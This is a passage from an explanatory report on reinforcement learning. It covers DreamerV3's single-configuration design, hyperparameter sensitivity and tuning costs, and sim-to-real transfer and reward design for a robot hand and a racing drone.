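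The result supports reusing the algorithm, but it provides little evidence about reusing a configuration, because the researchers tuned every method separately for each game. Tuning one algorithm on one game took 150 runs of about 49 processor-hours each, or roughly 7,400 processor-hours in total. The researchers suspect that PPO looked weak in earlier comparisons partly because its usual entropy bonus is too small for these games. They warn that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach, and that longer training might change the ranking.

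### DreamerV3's world model

DreamerV3 is designed to work across video games, simulated robots and three-dimensional worlds with a single configuration. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes three networks that learn at the same time: a world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function).

The world model learns from stored sequences of real experience. At each time step t it does the following:

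1. A sequence model updates a memory, hₜ, from the previous memory, the previous code and the previous action.
2. A predictor guesses the current code, zₜ, from the memory alone.
3. An encoder computes the actual code from the memory and the new observation, xₜ. The code is a set of choices from fixed lists of categories.
4. Other parts of the model use hₜ and zₜ to predict the reward, predict whether the episode will continue, and reconstruct the observation.

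The second step lets the model run without the environment. Starting from a stored situation, the actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the predictor supplies the next code in place of a real observation. The model also predicts the reward. This repeats for 16 steps, and the actor and critic learn from the imagined sequences.

The training targets include the critic's estimates to account for rewards beyond the sixteenth step. The target for each step is the predicted reward plus a discounted mixture of the critic's estimate (5%) and the target for the following step (95%). The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5% of its value.

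MuZero also learns a world model, but it uses the model to search before every move. DreamerV3 uses its model only for training and takes actions directly from the actor when it plays. Unlike MuZero's model, DreamerV3's is also trained to reconstruct observations, so the model can learn even when the agent earns no reward.

### How DreamerV3 copes with different tasks

Hafner and colleagues kept the configuration fixed by transforming or rescaling the numbers that vary most between tasks. One transformation, symlog, compresses large values of either sign, and symexp reverses it:

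symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

symexp(x) = sign(x) × (e^|x| − 1)

Symlog turns a reward of 1 into about 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 into about 6.91. If a network starts by predicting 0, its error on the larger reward is then 10 times its error on the smaller one, instead of 1,000 times. DQN's clipping would have turned both rewards into 1. Symlog makes predictions of large numbers less precise. An error of 0.1 on the compressed scale turns a prediction of 1,000 into about 1,105. DreamerV3 uses symlog for observations that come as lists of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints.

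Symlog alone would give poor predictions of uncertain rewards. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 1,000 with equal chance, the average reward is 500. But a network trained with squared error on the symlog values would learn their average, about 3.45, which converts back to a reward of about 31.

DreamerV3 therefore predicts rewards and returns by spreading probability over fixed values, or bins, whose spacing grows exponentially from small numbers to huge ones. Its prediction is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, it can put half the probability on 0 and half near 1,000, which gives the correct average of 500.

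Each training target becomes a "two-hot" list, with weight on the two nearest bins and zeros elsewhere. Suppose two neighbouring bins stand at 1.72 and 6.39 and the target is 3. The lower bin gets a weight of 0.73 and the upper one 0.27, because 0.73 × 1.72 + 0.27 × 6.39 is about 3. The loss compares these weights with the network's probabilities:

loss = −Σ twohot(y) × log p

This formula does not include the bins' values, so a bin with a value of one million does not produce a larger update than a bin with a value of one.

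The world model needs a different kind of balance. Its codes should keep the details that matter but still be predictable. Earlier versions needed a different setting for each visual style, because a three-dimensional scene is full of irrelevant detail, while in a simple game a single pixel may be the ball. DreamerV3 uses two losses based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

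dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

representation loss = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p is the predictor's. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) marks a distribution that is treated as fixed during training. The dynamics loss moves the predictor towards the encoder's codes. The representation loss makes the codes easier to predict, but it has only a tenth of the weight so that the encoder does not discard useful detail. Once the divergence falls below 1, both losses are constant and stop affecting the network's weights, so training can focus on reconstruction. This technique is called "free bits".

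Finally, the actor needs a suitable balance between reward and exploration. DreamerV3 measures the spread of recent returns and divides each advantage by it:

S = smoothed (95th percentile of returns − 5th percentile)

scaled advantage = (return − critic's estimate) / max(1, S)

If most returns lie between 0 and 500, an advantage of 50 becomes 0.1. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme episodes from setting the scale. If all returns lie between 0 and 0.1, the divisor is 1 and the advantage is unchanged. PPO's usual normalisation would enlarge such small differences, which may be mostly noise, until they outweighed the entropy bonus and suppressed exploration. Because returns are on a similar scale across tasks, the same entropy bonus (0.0003) can work for all of them.

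### Results on more than 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on eight sets of tasks. It beat a version of MuZero on 57 Atari games with 200 million frames of experience per game, far fewer than the 20 billion used for MuZero's best results. On DMLab, a set of three-dimensional tasks, it beat two specialised agents with a tenth of their data. It matched the best algorithms at controlling simulated robots from joint measurements and beat them when it had only camera images. An algorithm called EfficientZero scored higher on Atari100k, which allows about two hours of play per game, although it used a different set-up. PPO, also with one configuration, scored lower than DreamerV3 on every benchmark.

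These results are uneven compared with human world records. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that DreamerV3 scored 314,947 in Time Pilot, where the record is 65,300. In Asteroids, it scored 348,684 against a record of more than 10 million. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 1,852, less than PPO's 2,368 and far below the human baseline.

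Hafner and colleagues tested the techniques by removing them one at a time on 14 tasks, and average performance fell each time. The balanced KL losses mattered most, followed by return scaling and the two-hot predictions. But each technique was critical only for some tasks and made little difference to others. The single configuration therefore works because it combines solutions to many known problems, and a new task may present a problem its designers did not encounter. In a separate test, performance depended more on learning to reconstruct observations than on learning to predict rewards and values.

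### The Minecraft diamond

Minecraft was a harder test because Hafner and colleagues could not tune extensively for it. To get a diamond, a player must obtain 12 items in sequence, starting with a log and ending with an iron pickaxe and the diamond. The agent received a small image of the world and a list of its possessions, and chose among 25 actions. Its reward was +1 the first time it obtained each item in an episode, plus tiny rewards and penalties for changes in health. An episode lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes.

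In Minecraft, all ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples or a sequence of easier practice tasks. The algorithms PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow never found one, although the researchers had tuned the last two for the game. On the project page, Hafner and colleagues report that the first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play.

DreamerV3 is far from superhuman at finding diamonds in Minecraft. By the end of training, its agents got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, while expert players need 20 to 30 minutes to find one, according to Scientific American (2025).

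Even with the default configuration, the researchers also had to work on the environment. They turned a complicated set of controls into a simple list of actions, tested the game by hand and fixed several bugs. One bug ended the episode when the agent broke the diamond ore, often before it could collect the diamond and the reward.

The DreamerV3 team also made Minecraft blocks break faster, as earlier researchers had done. In the normal game, a player must hold down a button for hundreds of steps to break a block. An untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would hold the button for 400 steps with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

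Each DreamerV3 run took about nine days on one graphics processor, or roughly 214 GPU-hours. VPT, an earlier system from OpenAI, used 720 processors for nine days, as well as recordings of human play. This comparison exaggerates DreamerV3's saving in computing, because VPT had to break blocks at normal speed and craft items with a mouse. DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds from recorded data, without practising in the game (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

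### What users still have to choose

Hafner and colleagues used one configuration except for a few settings that they changed between benchmarks. The replay ratio is the number of stored steps the agent trains on for each new step it collects. The action repeat is the number of steps for which the environment repeats each chosen action. The table gives the values from the earlier version of the paper.

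| Benchmark | Environment steps | Action repeat | Replay ratio | Parameters | Days on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | 200 million | 4 | 32 | 200 million | 7.7 |
| Atari100k, 26 games | 400,000 | 4 | 128 | 200 million | 0.1 |
| ProcGen, 16 games with random levels | 50 million | 1 | 64 | 200 million | 16.1 |
| DMLab, 30 three-dimensional tasks | 100 million | 4 | 32 | 200 million | 2.9 |
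| Minecraft | 100 million | 1 | 32 | 200 million | 8.9 |
| BSuite, 23 small diagnostic tasks | Varies | 1 | 1,024 | 200 million | 0.5 |
| Robot control from joint data, 18 tasks | 500,000 | 2 | 512 | 12 million | 0.3 |
| Robot control from images, 20 tasks | 1 million | 2 | 512 | 12 million | 0.1 |

Model size and replay ratio are easier to choose than a step size. In tests on two environments, larger models and higher replay ratios gave predictably better results, so the choice depends mainly on how much computing a builder has and how hard new experience is to collect. Other settings follow from the benchmark's rules or the speed of the simulator. A fixed configuration reduces the number of runs, but a single pass through the 57 Atari games still takes about 439 GPU-days.

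Later users have kept most of DreamerV3's default settings. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) modifies the world model and uses one configuration for all its robot benchmarks. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) also starts from DreamerV3's settings, but uses a replay ratio of 512 for robot control and 32 for DMLab. For *ForagerSim* (2026), a simulation that tests memory and navigation, researchers changed seven defaults, including model size and training sequence length. Both DreamerV3 and PPO struggled there to learn to return home after finding a target, which a human player could do repeatedly.

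Default settings can also complicate comparisons between algorithms. DreamerV3's Atari defaults include sharper images, a larger set of joystick actions and a higher discount factor than another common baseline uses. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed all three before comparing DreamerV3 with its own method.

### Rivals with a single configuration

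DreamerV3's strongest competition comes from algorithms for continuous control. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) used one configuration for 104 tasks with simulated robots and muscles. Before each action, TD-MPC2 plans with a learned world model that does not reconstruct observations. It cannot compare every possible action, so it samples short sequences of actions, scores them by their predicted rewards and final value, and samples again around the best ones. It then takes the first action of the resulting plan and plans again.

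In Hansen and colleagues' tests, DreamerV3 was prone to numerical instability when training on tasks with a simulated dog, and needed far more experience than TD-MPC2 to control a humanoid. Hafner and colleagues had found that the two algorithms performed about equally well on robot control from joint data, but their 20 tasks included neither the dog nor the humanoid.

Fujimoto and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested their own algorithm, MR.Q, on 118 environments with one configuration. DreamerV3 failed to learn the dog and humanoid tasks, and it did worse than TD3 on Gym, another set of simulated walking and running tasks. Two separate teams have reported this weakness, although both developed competing algorithms. DreamerV3's success on more than 150 tasks evidently did not guarantee success on a more complicated robot in the same simulator.

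MR.Q trains its network to predict the next situation and the reward, but it does not use these predictions to simulate sequences or to plan. They only help the network build a useful internal description, from which it learns the values of actions. MR.Q had the best average score on the DeepMind Control suite, both with joint data and with images as input. On Atari it beat PPO, DQN and Rainbow but lost to DreamerV3, whose model had 40 times as many parameters. On Gym it finished slightly behind TD7, a specialised successor to TD3.

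Fujimoto and colleagues also found that a design choice that suits one benchmark can hurt performance on another. When they replaced MR.Q's two-hot reward loss with ordinary squared error, its average Gym score rose by 0.10 (where 1 is TD3's level), which was within the margin of error. Its Atari score fell by 0.79 (where 1 is the human baseline). A single configuration may therefore give up a little performance on some tasks to avoid failure on others.

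A team that included Scott Fujimoto, the first author of the MR.Q paper, later added planning to the algorithm. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding TD-MPC2's planning method without other changes cut MR.Q's Gym score from 1.46 to 0.67. The world model was accurate enough, but planning favoured actions whose values the network overestimated. The team's solution, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate. With one configuration for more than 50 continuous-control tasks, it scored 1.54 on Gym and 0.58 on humanoid tasks that involve hands, where the next best algorithm scored 0.44. But it scored 0.81 on the DeepMind Control suite, below MR.Q's 0.84 and the 0.86 of BMPC, an extension of TD-MPC2. Chang and colleagues did not test MRS.Q on Atari or compare it with DreamerV3.

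None of these algorithms leads on every benchmark, so someone with a new task may have to try several.

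## How much tuning each new environment still needs

Even closely related tasks can need different settings. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), researchers tuned PPO until it learned perpendicular parking. The same settings worked for diagonal parking but failed for parallel parking, even with a reward adapted to that task. To do as well at parallel parking, PPO needed different learning rates, larger stores of experience, larger batches and longer training.

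DreamerV3 did well on many tasks with one configuration, but its results don't show how much better it would have done with separate tuning for each task. A builder needs to know that before deciding whether to pay for tuning.

### Sensitivity: how much tuning adds

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to measure this. Researchers run an algorithm with many configurations in several environments and calculate two averages. The tuned score uses the best configuration for each environment, and the fixed score uses the single configuration with the best average across all of them. An algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity is the difference:

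sensitivity = tuned score − fixed score

Suppose there are two environments and two settings:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Setting B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Best setting for each | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The tuned score is 0.85. The best fixed setting is B, with 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

The scores have to be on a common scale before anyone can average them. In Adkins and colleagues' experiments, PPO's best return was about 2,312 for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah and about 33 for one called Swimmer, so a plain average would have almost ignored Swimmer. For each environment, they set 0 at the 5th percentile of all observed results (p₅) and 1 at the 95th (p₉₅):

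normalised score = (score − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

An algorithm's measured sensitivity to its settings depends on which environments and settings the researchers test. Adding easy environments, where every setting works, makes the algorithm look less sensitive. Low sensitivity is useful only if the algorithm also scores well, because one that fails with every setting has low sensitivity too.

### How many settings need changing

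Newer algorithms tend to have more hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues count 16 for DQN, 25 for Rainbow, 34 for Agent57 (a later Atari program), 24 for PPO and 41 for DreamerV3, leaving out those that describe the network's design. These counts are a poor guide to how much tuning is needed, because most hyperparameters can usually stay at their defaults. DreamerV3 has the most on the list, although its developers designed it to work without retuning.

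A second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must vary between environments to reach 95% of the tuned score, with the rest kept at their values in the best fixed configuration. In the example above, 95% of 0.85 is about 0.81. If changing only B's learning rate raised its score in environment 1 from 0.6 to 0.83, the mean would be 0.815 and the effective dimensionality would be 1. A low number keeps the search small, because each extra hyperparameter multiplies the combinations to try.

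### DreamerV3's techniques in PPO

Adkins and colleagues used both measures to study PPO and six variants. Each variant added one technique for rescaling observations, advantages or the value function's targets. Several of these techniques came from DreamerV3.

The researchers varied four hyperparameters: the step sizes of the policy and value networks, the entropy bonus, and λ, which sets how much the training signal relies on actual later rewards rather than the value network's estimates. Five values of each gave 625 configurations. They ran every configuration 200 times on each of five simulated robots in Brax, a fast physics simulator. The experiments totalled 4.3 million runs and 13 trillion steps.

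Plain PPO needed noticeably different settings for these fairly similar robots. The best entropy bonus was 0.001 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 0.1 for Walker2d, a two-legged one. Hopper's best policy step size was a tenth of the value that suited the other four. None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity:

| Technique added to PPO | Tuned score | Sensitivity |
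|---|---|---|
| Normalising advantages within each batch | Higher | Higher, but by less than the score |
| Dividing advantages by the spread of returns, with or without DreamerV3's lower limit | Higher | Higher, and by more than the score |
| Applying symlog to value targets | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher |
| Normalising observations, or applying symlog to them | Little change | Perhaps slightly lower |

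The second row is awkward for DreamerV3's claims. Hafner and colleagues had found that return scaling was one of the most important parts of DreamerV3, but a builder who wanted one configuration for all five robots would have done better with plain PPO than with PPO plus that scaling. The fixed score equals the tuned score minus sensitivity, so it falls when sensitivity rises by more than the tuned score does.

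The difference in tasks may explain some of this. DreamerV3's techniques are meant to work across very different kinds of task, and Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that rewards on their five robots may not have varied enough in size for symlog on value targets to help. They also added the techniques to PPO one at a time, whereas DreamerV3 combines them with a world model and predicts returns with two-hot bins instead of symlog alone. The experiment suggests that copying one of DreamerV3's techniques into another algorithm won't remove the need for tuning, but given these differences it doesn't refute DreamerV3's results.

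### What a fixed configuration loses

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea of a single configuration into a test for algorithms. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every configuration in every environment a few times, for example three.
2. Convert each score to the share of all results in that environment that it beats.
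3. Choose the configuration with the highest average across environments.
4. Run that configuration many more times in each environment and report the results.

One experiment tested four algorithms, two based on DQN and two simpler ones, on six small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Using a single configuration for all six problems instead of tuning for each one sometimes lowered an algorithm's score by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the DQN-based algorithms looked reliable when tuned for each problem, but with a single configuration it did worse than random play on two of them.

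Tuning on a few environments and reusing the settings, as DQN's developers did with five Atari games, was also risky. Patterson and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies that tuned on two of the six problems and then tested on all six. The ranking of the four algorithms varied widely between these studies, even with 100 runs per setting. Settings chosen on other problems were likely to do worse than random on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game.

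*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence from Atari. It reports about 108,000 training runs on 26 games, varying 12 hyperparameters of two algorithms descended from DQN. The best settings for one game often did poorly on another. For example, batch sizes ranked very differently in Kangaroo and Gopher. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single configuration will ever perform strongly in every environment. They did not test DreamerV3, and neither algorithm they tested has DreamerV3's full set of techniques for handling different reward sizes.

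### Better defaults from earlier tasks

A builder who can't afford to search for good settings could start from ones that worked on other tasks. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by training 162,864 policies on 114 datasets of robot control, navigation and Atari play. They used ten algorithms and typically tried about 200 configurations for each pair of algorithm and dataset.

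On the robot and navigation tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but on Atari the best score kept rising throughout the search. Most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, but which ones mattered often changed from one dataset to another. For ACT, an algorithm that predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the length of the sequence mattered more on several datasets, so tuning only the usual hyperparameters can miss the most important one.

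To produce better defaults, Omi and colleagues pooled the top 10% of trials from each environment, then used the median of each numerical hyperparameter and the most common value of each categorical one. They tested these defaults with six algorithms on 25 environments left out of the calculation.

They scored the results on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the average performance in the dataset. Their summary measure was the interquartile mean (IQM), the average after discarding the top and bottom quarters of results:

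| Settings | IQM | Trials in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Software library's defaults | 0.47 | None |
| Defaults from other environments | 0.70 | None |
| Full tuning | 0.93 | About 200 |

The new defaults therefore gave half the benefit of full tuning without any trials in the new environment. This saving comes from reuse, because someone else has already run the earlier searches. The other half still required tuning for each task.

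JumpStart's algorithms learn only from fixed datasets. In live training, where an algorithm collects new experience as it learns, a bad setting also affects the data, because a poor policy may never reach the situations it needs to learn from. The 25-to-50 figure and the value of the new defaults may therefore not carry over to live training. Omi and colleagues also still needed a simulator, because they tested every policy by running it for 100 episodes.

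### The same settings in different code

Published settings may not work with a different implementation of the same algorithm. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five widely used versions of PPO on 56 Atari games with matching hyperparameters. Three versions exceeded the usual human baseline in half of their trials, but the other two did so in fewer than 15%, and the researchers suspect serious bugs.

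The three better versions still differed significantly in nine games. Part of the reason was a default in the software that ran the games. Two versions capped episodes at 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, while OpenAI's version allowed longer episodes. In Atlantis, OpenAI's version averaged about 2.1 million points and the other two scored between 880,000 and 950,000. When Hundal and colleagues imposed the same limit on all three, OpenAI's average fell to about 850,000. The limit removed the significant differences in three of the nine games, but the researchers could not explain the differences in the other six.

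Implementation details can also change which settings look best. Hundal and colleagues used a different version of the code to repeat part of an earlier study that recommended hyperparameters for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control. Two of the three recommendations they checked did not hold up.

The simulator also affects performance. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites results for A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, on HalfCheetah. With the same configuration, A2C scored 3,041 in one physics simulator and 2,107 in another. A builder therefore needs some training runs to find out whether downloaded code and settings work together on the new task.

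### What 25 to 50 trials cost

The cost of a search depends mostly on the length of one training run. The table shows what 25 to 50 runs would cost for five jobs, assuming a round $2 per GPU-hour. The comparison is rough because the jobs used different processors and JumpStart's range may not suit every job. The last row comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models.

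| Training job | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 25–50 runs | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on a Brax robot (Adkins and colleagues) | 0.009 (about 33 seconds) | 0.2–0.5 | $1 or less |
| A policy from a fixed dataset (Omi and colleagues) | About 6 | 150–300 | $300–$600 |
| An Atari game, 40 million frames (Obando-Ceron and colleagues) | 24–48 | 600–2,400 | $1,200–$4,800 |
| DreamerV3 in Minecraft (Hafner and colleagues) | About 214 | 5,350–10,700 | $10,700–$21,400 |
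| A long language-model run (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*) | 16,000 | 400,000–800,000 | $800,000–$1.6 million |

Once the simulator exists, trying all 625 of Adkins and colleagues' configurations on the Brax robot would cost less than $12, so a fixed configuration saves very little money there. In Minecraft, it can save thousands of dollars for each new task, and for the language model it can save a million dollars.

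These figures assume one run per configuration, but one run may not be enough to judge a configuration. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the random starting point. On one simple task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed. A builder who tried that configuration once would have a 30% chance of rejecting it because of bad luck. Running every configuration three times would reduce that risk but triple the bill.

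Comparing algorithms reliably also takes repeated runs. Patterson and colleagues simulated studies that tuned four algorithms separately for Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum. The algorithms were ranked wrongly in 47% of the studies with three runs per setting and in 22% of those with 30.

A search doesn't have to run every configuration the same number of times, though. In JumpStart, results varied more between configurations than between repeated runs in 92% of cases. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about the same size, so it makes sense to try many configurations once or a few times and save most of the repeats for those that perform best, much as Patterson and colleagues' procedure does.

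### Tuning on a smaller version

When full runs take a lot of compute, teams often tune with shorter runs or smaller networks. In Obando-Ceron and colleagues' Atari experiments, short runs took 2 to 4 hours and long ones took one to two days, so tuning with short runs would take roughly a twelfth of the time.

The best settings for short runs were usually not the best for long ones, even with the same algorithm and game. One of the settings that most needed retuning was a small constant in the optimiser, the routine that updates the network's weights. The constant mainly prevents numerical errors, so few builders would think of tuning it.

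The reverse problem had already misled researchers. Rainbow, whose settings suited long training, lost to a newer algorithm called SimPLe on Atari100k, the short-training benchmark. Another team then retuned Rainbow for short training without changing the algorithm, and it beat SimPLe.

A more careful approach is to measure how the best settings change as runs get larger, then extend the trend. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, did this with A2C in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They looked for the best batch size B and learning rate at several computing budgets C, and fitted each with a power law. For batch size, the law has this form:

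B = a × Cᵈ

In Starpilot, the exponent d was 0.39, so the best batch size grew by a factor of about 2.5 (10^0.39) for every tenfold increase in computing. In Craftax, d was 0.26 and the factor was about 1.8. The best batch size from a small run would therefore be too small for a large one. The best learning rate changed much less.

The researchers tested the predictions at ten times the largest budget they had used to fit the trend. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot, compared with 32.3 for the best settings found in a full search. In Craftax, they scored 63.5, compared with 64.8. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) also reports that small runs can predict the best settings for large ones, for algorithms that learn value functions from temporal differences, the same broad family that Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied. These results are compatible with the Atari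 findings because the best settings can change with the length of training and still follow a predictable trend.

Finding the trend can also take a lot of computing. At each computing budget, Zheng and colleagues tested seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four network sizes, or 196 combinations. They later used the fitted laws to set up a Craftax run 100 times larger than the largest of these trials, which set a record of 54.0% on that benchmark. Even with one run per combination, the 196 trials at the largest budget would have used about twice as much computing as the record run. A builder could test far fewer combinations, but the method is most useful when several large runs can share the same trend.

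In a new environment, the best network size may also not follow a simple trend. In Craftax, it did not always grow with the budget, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a law relating the two.

Language-model developers face the same choice, but their trials use much more GPU time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* first compared design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because some choices became unstable in longer runs. It then combined the best choices in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, using the first 8,000 to predict the rest. Each of the preliminary runs used as much GPU time as 16 to 19 complete DreamerV3 runs in Minecraft.

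## Robots: simulators, rewards and the gap to the real world

In 2018, OpenAI used the same code to train OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the five-a-side online battle game Dota 2, and a robot hand that turned a block in its palm to match a target orientation. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) report in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* that they used OpenAI Five's implementation of PPO for the hand without modification and that it needed little tuning. The hand trained on 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics processors, far fewer than the 128,000 processors and 256 graphics processors used for OpenAI Five, according to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019).

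Most of the other parts were specific to the hand:

| Part | What the team did |
|---|---|
| PPO and the software that runs it on many machines | Reused both from OpenAI Five |
| Simulator | Improved an existing model of the hand and calibrated it against the real one |
| Randomised physics | Chose ranges for masses, friction, damping and other properties |
| Inputs | Supplied fingertip and block positions, but left out the touch sensors, which are hard to simulate |
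| Actions | Divided each joint's movement into 11 options, which worked much better than continuous commands |
| Vision | Trained a separate network to locate the block with three cameras |
| Reward | Rewarded each reduction in the angle to the target, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block |
| Apparatus | Set up a cage with 16 motion-tracking cameras, and repaired the hand when it broke |

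The median number of successful rotations in a row was 50 in simulation, where the team counted no higher, and 13 on the real hand.

### From the simulator to the machine

Robots usually learn in simulation because real attempts are slow and damage the hardware. But simulators are only approximate. OpenAI's simulated hand turned its joints directly, for example, whereas the real hand pulls them with tendons. A policy can come to depend on such errors and then fail on the real machine.

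Engineers usually deal with this in five steps. A good example is the racing drone that Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues built at Delft University of Technology for a competition in Abu Dhabi (*MonoRace*, 2026).

1. They model the robot. Measuring the quantities in such a model is called system identification. The Delft model has 30 adjustable parameters for thrust, drag, rotation and the motors. The team estimated most of them from recorded flights, and measured the effects of the drone's uneven weight by throwing it, spinning, without its propellers.
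2. They randomise the parameters. At the start of each simulated flight, the Delft simulator drew new values around the measured ones, usually within 40% or 50%.
3. They train the policy on many simulations in parallel. OpenAI's 384 machines produced about two years of simulated experience an hour.
4. They put the policy on the robot. The drone's network had only three layers of 64 neurons, small enough to run on the flight controller and command the motors 500 times a second.
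5. They correct the remaining mismatch. The drone's camera shifted in its mount after crashes and repairs, so the team flew a lap with a cautious policy and compared where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have been. An optimiser then adjusted the assumed camera angles, and in tests it got them right to within about one degree.

Randomisation works because a policy trained with many values of friction can't rely on any one of them. If the network also has a memory, it can infer the properties of the object or machine it is controlling. After the robot hand had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its network's memory could be used to predict correctly whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

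Andrychowicz and colleagues tested several versions of the training on the real hand, with ten trials for each:

| Training | Median rotations in a row |
|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 |
| No randomised physics | 2 |
| No simulation of effects such as delays and slack in the motors | 2 |
| No randomisations | 0 |
| All randomisations, but a policy without memory | 3.5 |

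Individual trials varied widely (from 1 to 50 rotations with full randomisation), so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the fall from 13 to 0 is hard to explain that way. Randomisation also made training much slower. The policy learned to rotate the block after about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of real time) without randomisation, but needed about 100 years (50 hours) to reach the same performance with it.

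Hyperparameters may also affect how well a policy transfers. Kong and colleagues trained 9,600 policies in one of two physics simulators and tested each in the other. With PPO, higher learning rates and lower discount factors tended to reduce the drop in score between simulators. But this is a weak guide for builders, because a policy that scores badly in both simulators also shows a small drop.

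A new robot requires all five steps. A new task on the same robot can reuse the model of the robot, but it needs a new reward and a new training run, and sometimes more randomisation. When OpenAI's team replaced the block with a sphere, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because the team had not randomised the physics of rolling.

Later teams can also do similar work with cheaper equipment. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a system that reorients objects with a robot hand costing about a tenth as much as OpenAI's, three ordinary cameras and far less computing. OpenAI had already used an existing algorithm, so these savings must have come mostly from the equipment and the training set-up.

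### The reward for a racing drone

The Delft team's reward has eight terms. The simulator calculates them 100 times a second and adds them up.

| Term | Reward or penalty | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | + distance gained towards the next gate | Fast flight along the course |
| Gate | + a bonus for each gate passed | Completing the course |
| Rotation | − the square of the rotation speed | Smooth flight |
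| Offset | − the distance from the gate's centre when passing through | A safety margin |
| Perception | − the angle between the camera's direction and the next gate, if above 60° | Keeping the gate in view |
| Motor change | − large jumps in the motor commands | Protecting the motors |
| Low throttle | − motor commands below half power | Protecting the motors |
| Crash | − 10 | Survival |

Someone has to choose a weight for each term. One policy, called M17 after its best time of about 17 seconds, used a weight of 0.05 for the perception penalty. At 20 metres a second, a drone flying straight towards a gate gains 0.2 metres per step, for a reward of 0.2. If its camera points 70° (1.22 radians) away from the gate, the penalty is 0.05 × 1.22, or about 0.06, which cancels nearly a third of that reward. Four slower policies used a weight of 0.01, which reduces the penalty to about 0.01. M16,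 the fastest, used 0.1. M17's penalty for a crash equals its reward for 10 metres of progress.

The team added some of the reward terms to fix problems with earlier policies. One early policy switched the motors between minimum and maximum power so often that they overheated. The team first added the low-throttle penalty, then found that penalising large changes worked better. Only one of the six competition policies used the low-throttle term. For the two most cautious policies, the team also capped the progress reward at 10 metres a second, so flying faster than that earned nothing extra.

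The perception term exists because the drone's vision and control are separate. The control network receives an estimate of the drone's position instead of the image, so only this term trains it to keep the next gate in view. *SkyDreamer* (2025), about a drone that learns to fly from camera images, criticises such terms for introducing human bias. A network that learned vision and control together could learn when it was useful to point the camera at a gate. Language models can also write rewards now, but problems such as overheating motors may only appear once the robot is running.

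### Races and matches against strong players

Swift was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots head to head. It raced them in 2022, and its developers published the results in 2023. Its policy issued the same kinds of command as a human pilot, and it located itself with a stereo camera, motion sensors and a network that detected gates. The team used motion-capture data to train a correction for its position estimates. According to Bahnam and colleagues, Swift reached about 22 metres a second on an indoor track, won several races and set the fastest time.

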